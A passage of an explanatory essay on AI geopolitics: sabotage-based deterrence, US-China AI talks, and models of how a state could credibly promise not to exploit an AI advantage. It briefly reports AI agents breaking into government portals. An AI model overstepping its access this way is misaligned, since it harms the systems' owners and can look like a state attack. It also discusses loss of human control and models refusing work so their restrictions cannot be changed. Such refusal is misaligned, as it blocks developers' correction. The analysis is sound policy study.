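The sabotage would escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on the rival project, then secretly interfere with its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. To keep such attacks from leading to a general war, the three recommended making these stages known in advance and building data centres far from cities. They also favoured inspections, so that states would not attack out of fear of what a rival might be hiding.

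The proposal is close to the case in which Debs and Monteiro find that peace holds, with sabotage in place of war, and it has the same weak point. A state would lose less by sabotage than by war, which makes the threat believable but also makes an attack worthwhile on slight suspicion. A state might keep disrupting a rival that was training an ordinary commercial model, and the rival would have good reason to retaliate.

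The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, criticised the idea in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). It argued that progress towards dominance in AI, unlike a nuclear attack, is gradual and largely invisible, so a state might not know when to act. Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), accepted deterrence in principle but wanted clearer and earlier limits, because waiting until AI systems are improving themselves could leave too little time to respond. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubted that the plan would bring the promised stability. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

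Sabotage would also have to keep working. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an interruption might set them back only hours unless the attacker also corrupted the copies or destroyed the chips. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, slowed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. Under mutual assured destruction, each side could deter the other by keeping its own weapons, without having to sabotage the other's. If dominance came from better software running on a modest number of chips, there might be no obvious target.

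The threat of sabotage is most believable against a few enormous data centres that can't be hidden, so it gives a state that fears sabotage a reason to scatter and bury its chips, which would make inspection harder. Wang has since moved to Meta as chief AI officer. In November 2026 he published an essay warning that people might not keep control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, a state has reason to fear its own success as well as its rival's, and both governments would gain more from slowing down together than the bargaining models suggest.

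### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September, alongside trade talks in the United States. On 25 September, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warnings about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on chips, training or models.

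In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a wider agenda in which he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Although each country would still test its own models, shared testing methods could become a first step towards verification, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until both sides agree on how to measure them.

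The incident channel is the most concrete result. It could prevent the kind of mistake that false alarms nearly caused in 1979 and 1983. AI agents, programs that act online with little supervision, make such mistakes more likely. Veja's Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* says that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and several American government pages. A government that found such an agent in its own networks might take it for an attack by a rival state, and would have even more reason to under a policy of mutual sabotage.

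The channel still lacked working rules in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A warning also depends on the sender's honesty. To report that a secret project had gone wrong, a state would have to admit that the project existed, which is what its rival most wants to know.

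Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this pledge, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Trump told reporters that some minimal safeguards would be good but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

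The two governments also disagree about who should oversee AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Trump or a successor would have to change that policy for the United States to accept an international inspectorate of the kind Scher and colleagues propose.

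Meanwhile American policy is to stay ahead. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and he saw no conflict between competing and the understanding on military use. The chip rules had become public three days before the presidents met. Export controls limit one side's capability, but they are not a bargain over power, because China gets nothing for accepting them and is trying to get around them.

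The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and the presidents expected to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an agreement to exchange views will not bind his successor.

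## Promises not to use an AI advantage

Under Fearon's theory, Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen was worthless, because he gave up nothing to make it and it covered conduct years ahead. But if neither government accepts limits on AI, each will have to decide how much to believe such assurances.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asked how the United States could make a promise not to use an AI advantage believable. They suppose that it gains a decisive strategic advantage by acquiring powerful AI well before anyone else. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared it might still attack first. The worst a rival could fear is "trampling", their term for the United States ending the rival's existence as an independent state. Restraint means choosing not to do this even when AI makes it easy. Limits, shared gains and sabotage all aim to stop any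 country from getting so far ahead, whereas restraint is meant to work after one has.

American companies, not the government, are building these AI systems, but Patell and Guest address the government because it buys from the companies and might one day control them. Rivals may also see no difference between the companies and the government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the wins as a sign of American state power.

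### Why the promise is hard to believe

The first obstacle is how much a country could gain from an AI advantage. A penalty that would deter the United States today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Foreign governments punish broken promises by refusing later cooperation, but a country that no longer needed their cooperation could ignore this. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

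The other obstacle is the type shift problem. A state's "type" is how much its leaders would want to exploit an advantage. It can change when new leaders take office or when gaining power changes the existing ones. Nobody in government has ever held a decisive advantage over every other country, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how an official would behave with one. Britain faced a mild form of this problem when Truman inherited Roosevelt's promises of atomic cooperation and interpreted them narrowly.

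### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can try to overcome these doubts by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest sort costs by when a state incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct, and test each kind in a simple game. In the game, only the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and its rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains its AI advantage and decides whether to use it.

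Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war. An aggressive United States would gain 50 from using its AI advantage and a restrained one would gain nothing, while the rival would lose 40 if the advantage were used. Peace without exploitation counts as zero for both.

The most familiar signal is tying hands, which means arranging to face a penalty for breaking a promise. A president might publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a breach. In the example, the penalty must be worth at least 50 to deter an aggressive government from making the vow, waiting and then breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that public anger would be that large a penalty. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

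Sunk costs are costs a state pays up front, whatever it does later, such as the expense of mobilising troops in a crisis. They can show that a state is willing to fight, but not that it will be restrained. A restrained United States would spend up to 10 to avoid a war that costs 10. An aggressive one would spend up to 60, because it would avoid the same war and also gain the 50. It could therefore match any payment a restrained one would make.

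Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a base built to defend an ally, come later but are just as unavoidable, and they fail for the same reason.

Reducible costs are payments that a state can recover by behaving in a certain way. A government that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight recovers some of the expense if war comes, because fewer of its people die. To show restraint, a state would need a payment that it recovers by keeping the peace, such as a deposit that it forfeits if it attacks. The deposit would again have to be worth at least 50, but it would not depend on anyone's anger.

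In this game, the signals that work make exploitation unprofitable, even for an aggressive government. They reveal almost nothing about a government's intentions, since aggressive and non-aggressive governments would both send them. The exception is an aggressive government so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight at once than bind itself. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks revealed more, because an aggressive government would not have done the same. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to give up the tools a government could use to dominate others.

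Patell and Guest also calculate that if a restrained government may later turn aggressive, its rival should wait only while the probability of that change, *p*, is below the cost of war divided by the loss from being trampled. In the example, this limit is 10/40, or 25 percent. It applies only if the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government. A penalty large enough to do so would also stop a restrained government that later turned aggressive, unless the temptation had grown in the meantime.

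### Removing the option

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the relevant capabilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have them but refuse to use them, even when the operator asks. Such a guarantee would overcome both obstacles, because it would hold even if the prize grew or the president changed.

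The technical difficulties are severe. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. Rivals would have to check every powerful system they knew about and confirm that no secret ones existed, which raises the verification problems described earlier.

Even an AI system that followed its restrictions might help invent ordinary technologies that soldiers could then use without it, or help build a successor without those restrictions. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same restrictions. They warn that this could make errors permanent, because developers rely on being able to change a system's goals when they find something wrong. Whoever wrote the restrictions could also lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

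### Rules for models, officials and presidents

Most of their near-term proposals are weaker than a guarantee, and they expect any effect to come from combining the proposals. Regular diplomacy would let rivals observe whether American aims were changing. But private assurances are "cheap talk", and a government might learn too late that nobody had believed them.

Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already accepted the principle in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A rival would learn something from the text even if engineers could bypass it. Hardware could go further by preventing chips from running systems with certain capabilities, but its designers think the technology may take several more years to develop.

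Government officials could audit any removal of these restrictions, limit access to unrestricted models and change the specifications only through a public process. Presidents could appoint people with a record of caring about sovereignty to the posts that oversee secret weapons. The defense secretary can restrict reports on some of the most secret programmes to a few members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending that exemption for weapons derived from AI.

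They also want Congress to have more say before the United States attacks. Presidents have often used limited force without its approval, as in Libya in 2011 and against Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. A new law would need wording that covers AI-directed first strikes. A bill introduced in 2014 applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such a strike might meet neither condition. Covert action is another gap, because a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, or delay it.

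Some of these measures could alarm the people they are meant to reassure. New rules for AI-derived weapons might lead them to think such weapons were close. A stronger Congress would restrain a president only when it wanted to. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to keep a wartime promise to continue atomic cooperation with Britain.

### A company's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, offers a small example of how competition can affect a promise that its maker is free to rewrite. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with their dangers.

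In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew the unconditional promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

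These reasons may be sound, and the company announced the change openly. Still, only concern for its reputation held the company to the promise, and that was not enough once keeping it became more burdensome. A government whose survival depended on a similar American promise would worry about such a revision, however good the reasons.

The new version may be easier to believe because it requires less. A company with a long lead can pause without losing its place, so it has less reason to break its promise. The promise that Patell and Guest want is harder to keep, because a long lead is what would let a country gain by breaking it.

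### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

For cases in which ordinary measures would not be enough, Patell and Guest describe three schemes that they consider far outside current policy.

The first is a deposit held by a third party. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The 1479 treaty between Portugal and Castile set a fine that no court could have collected. This penalty would be easier to enforce because the host country would already hold the chips.

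Deciding when to return the deposit is difficult, since a government could keep its promise until it got its assets back and then attack. Letting the government use the chips remotely helps, because they could stay abroad indefinitely. The deposit would also have to be large enough to matter to a country that AI had enriched, and the custodian would have to be able to destroy it before American forces could recover it. The host government could also threaten to seize the chips in an unrelated dispute, so few countries would be acceptable to both the United States and its rivals.

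The second scheme, "active shields", uses weapons that either can fire only after an attack or cannot enter a rival's territory. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). A missile that only has to determine its own location would be easier to trust than one that has to judge who started a war. But the shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and the United States could not secretly alter them. Each side would also want rules that it knew how to get around.

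The third is automatic degradation, in which a first strike would trigger damage to the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. A rival might fake evidence of an attack to trigger that damage.

Patell and Guest compare automatic degradation with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Even a penalty designed to be automatic therefore depended on states to carry it out, and applying one to the strongest state would be harder.

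### How sure the rival is

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it difficult to promise restraint credibly if rivals were certain it would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. Doing so might be possible with a great deal of policy work and technical breakthroughs. They think rivals are more likely to be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, and whether it would then use it against them. In that case, modest reassurance might be enough.

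In the example above, the rival gains from attacking if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 25 percent. If it is certain that the United States will get the advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of misuse is below 25 percent. Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 percent chance that the United States will get it. The chance that the United States gets the advantage is then 30 percent, so the rival should wait unless it thinks misuse would be more than about 83 percent likely.

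The promise also need not last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs reassurance for only those five years.

This argument relies on uncertainty that may not last. If American laboratories came visibly closer to powerful AI, the rival's estimates would rise, and measures that had been sufficient might no longer be enough when the rival had little time left to act. Putting the slow measures in place early would be safer, but governments have little reason to accept the burdens while the danger looks remote.

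Uncertainty can also cause mistakes. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before the technology arrives, because governments may misjudge one another. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety. A rival that doubts the danger exists is more willing to wait, but doubt about what a particular data centre is doing may not have the same effect.

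### Trust, sabotage and resilience

Hendrycks and Khoja defended the threat of sabotage in September 2025, five months before the paper on restraint appeared. They wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Patell and Guest object that this ignores the option of building trust deliberately. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a bare promise can't be trusted, since nothing in the bargaining models makes one credible. But their remedy also requires trust, because each state must believe that the other will sabotage only projects that threaten it.

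Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that nobody race, and races only for fear that the other will. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, racing together 1, and holding back while the other races 0. A government should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

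Their argument depends on winning the race also being dangerous. They expect a race to raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. A government that believes it can avoid those dangers may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma then returns. Similarly, in a model from Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adding shared risks such as misuse or loss of control can create conditions for cooperation.

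In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. He therefore relies mainly on resilience: dispersing and defending AI facilities, securing infrastructure and keeping the ability to retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also rely on a resilient AI industry to deter attacks.

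Resilience has a practical advantage over restraint because a state can achieve it alone, without having to convince its rival of anything. But it protects the leader's AI programme without reassuring a rival that fears what the programme will produce. If the rival could no longer stop the programme with a limited attack, it might launch a larger one or build weapons faster. Karl Mueller, who contributed to both lines of work, acknowledges in his chapter of the 2025 volume that a state cannot both protect itself fully and reassure others by staying vulnerable.

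### How likely a preventive attack is

Some researchers think these remedies are less necessary. Fearon argues in the 2025 volume that AI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together, with no chance of a realistic test. The rival could add decoys, keep its command systems off computer networks or deliver bombs by means other than missiles.

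Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China and South Korea. Its nuclear weapons still make it very hard to invade, and American superiority has not forced it to disarm. In his account, nuclear weapons turn a conflict between major powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, into an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore win. A country defending its own survival would probably bid highest, which would limit even a much stronger opponent's power to coerce it.

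This answers much of the fear behind preventive war, because in Fearon's original theory a declining state worries about what its rival will later be able to demand without fighting. If he is right about nuclear weapons, the rival could not demand anything that threatened the state's survival. It could still make demands over Taiwan or trade, where the bidding would be closer. Fearon also accepts that AI might temporarily weaken a state's ability to retaliate, and that trying to restore it could be dangerous.

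The same weapons raise the cost of attacking. In the earlier example, if war cost the rival 36 instead of 10, attacking would make sense only if the rival thought its destruction was otherwise more than 90 percent likely.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three ways the race could lead to preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival's. These political judgements are drawn from scenarios, and no past case closely resembles those scenarios.

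Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening another state's existence, so a limited strike on data centres might not break a promise of restraint. This is a gap if the greater danger is that a leader will attack its follower's laboratories to stay ahead, because the follower then needs a promise against such attacks. Mazarr's pledge would cover them, but it would face the power shift problem in full, because the leader would be giving up its best chance to keep its lead.

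### AI among allies

Britain, Japan and the Netherlands will not attack the United States to stop it from building powerful AI, but they face a commitment problem that resembles Britain's after 1943. The United States may promise them access and later withdraw it, or use their dependence to dictate policy, as it did to Britain over Suez.

The United States continuously needs goods from its allies, as it needed uranium in 1948. This gives them an advantage that Britain lacked once it had handed over its atomic research. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms supply much of their memory. Mueller argues that rewards generally work best when the benefits continue and depend on good behaviour. The allies' leverage will shrink if American factories replace their products,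 or if powerful AI helps to design substitutes.

A joint project could give them a more formal say. Forethought, a research group, has suggested Intelsat as a model. The United States led this international satellite organisation from 1964, at first with about 61 percent of the votes, and in 1973 accepted a limit of 40 percent. This supports Ikenberry's argument that a leading state can gain by binding itself. But Intelsat carried telephone calls and television, and the United States kept its military satellites separate. A government might similarly share control of commercial AI while keeping its most powerful systems to itself.

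Mueller suggests that a multinational AI project could reassure Beijing even without Chinese members, if China thought that American allies would moderate American behaviour. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, but Britain traded it away in 1948. Chinese officials might see a coalition whose members could do the same as a larger opponent.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the 2025 volume, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as special hardware, watermarks or safety procedures, without trying to limit AI as a whole. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. A promise is easier to check if military and civilian systems look different. But a civilian model might still help to design a weapon, and labelling it would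 not reveal that.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are not allies, and they have no common enemy like the one that held Britain and the United States together after 1940. Either could leave any institution they share without losing much. The coalition that Scher and colleagues want them to lead would rely on verification because the two countries do not trust each other. If both governments came to fear losing control of AI as much as they fear each other, that danger could serve as a common enemy. Fearon sees a similar shared interest in keeping AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists. Cooperation on these dangers would not bind either government in how it treats the other, but it would give officials some practice in checking each other's claims.

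For now, peace over AI probably owes more to a low perceived threat than to any promise. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Mueller says China might be content to let American companies lead and then copy them, and that its leaders may doubt Washington could control what a private laboratory built. Britain's cabinet in 1862 also did not see the United States as a future superpower it needed to stop, and that belief kept Britain out of the American Civil War. But Britain's restraint depended on underestimating American strength, not on a settlement that could have lasted once the cabinet recognized its mistake.

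The American government could help keep the perceived threat low by not exaggerating what AI will do for its armed forces, as Mueller recommends. He concedes that it has little influence over how people describe AI, since companies seeking investment have strong reasons to promise that AI will transform everything. A state that wants to lead in AI also has to justify the effort, and each justification gives rivals another reason to fear it.

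Patell and Guest leave open how restraint would work if both countries promised it. With a mutual promise, the United States would not have to bind itself alone, as Anthropic did and found hard to sustain. A mutual promise could also allow matched deposits, in which each country keeps chips where it would lose them if it attacked. Neither country has proposed anything like this.

Mueller expects governments to believe actions over words when the two conflict. Trump's assurance to Xi came three days after the new American restrictions on remote access to chips.
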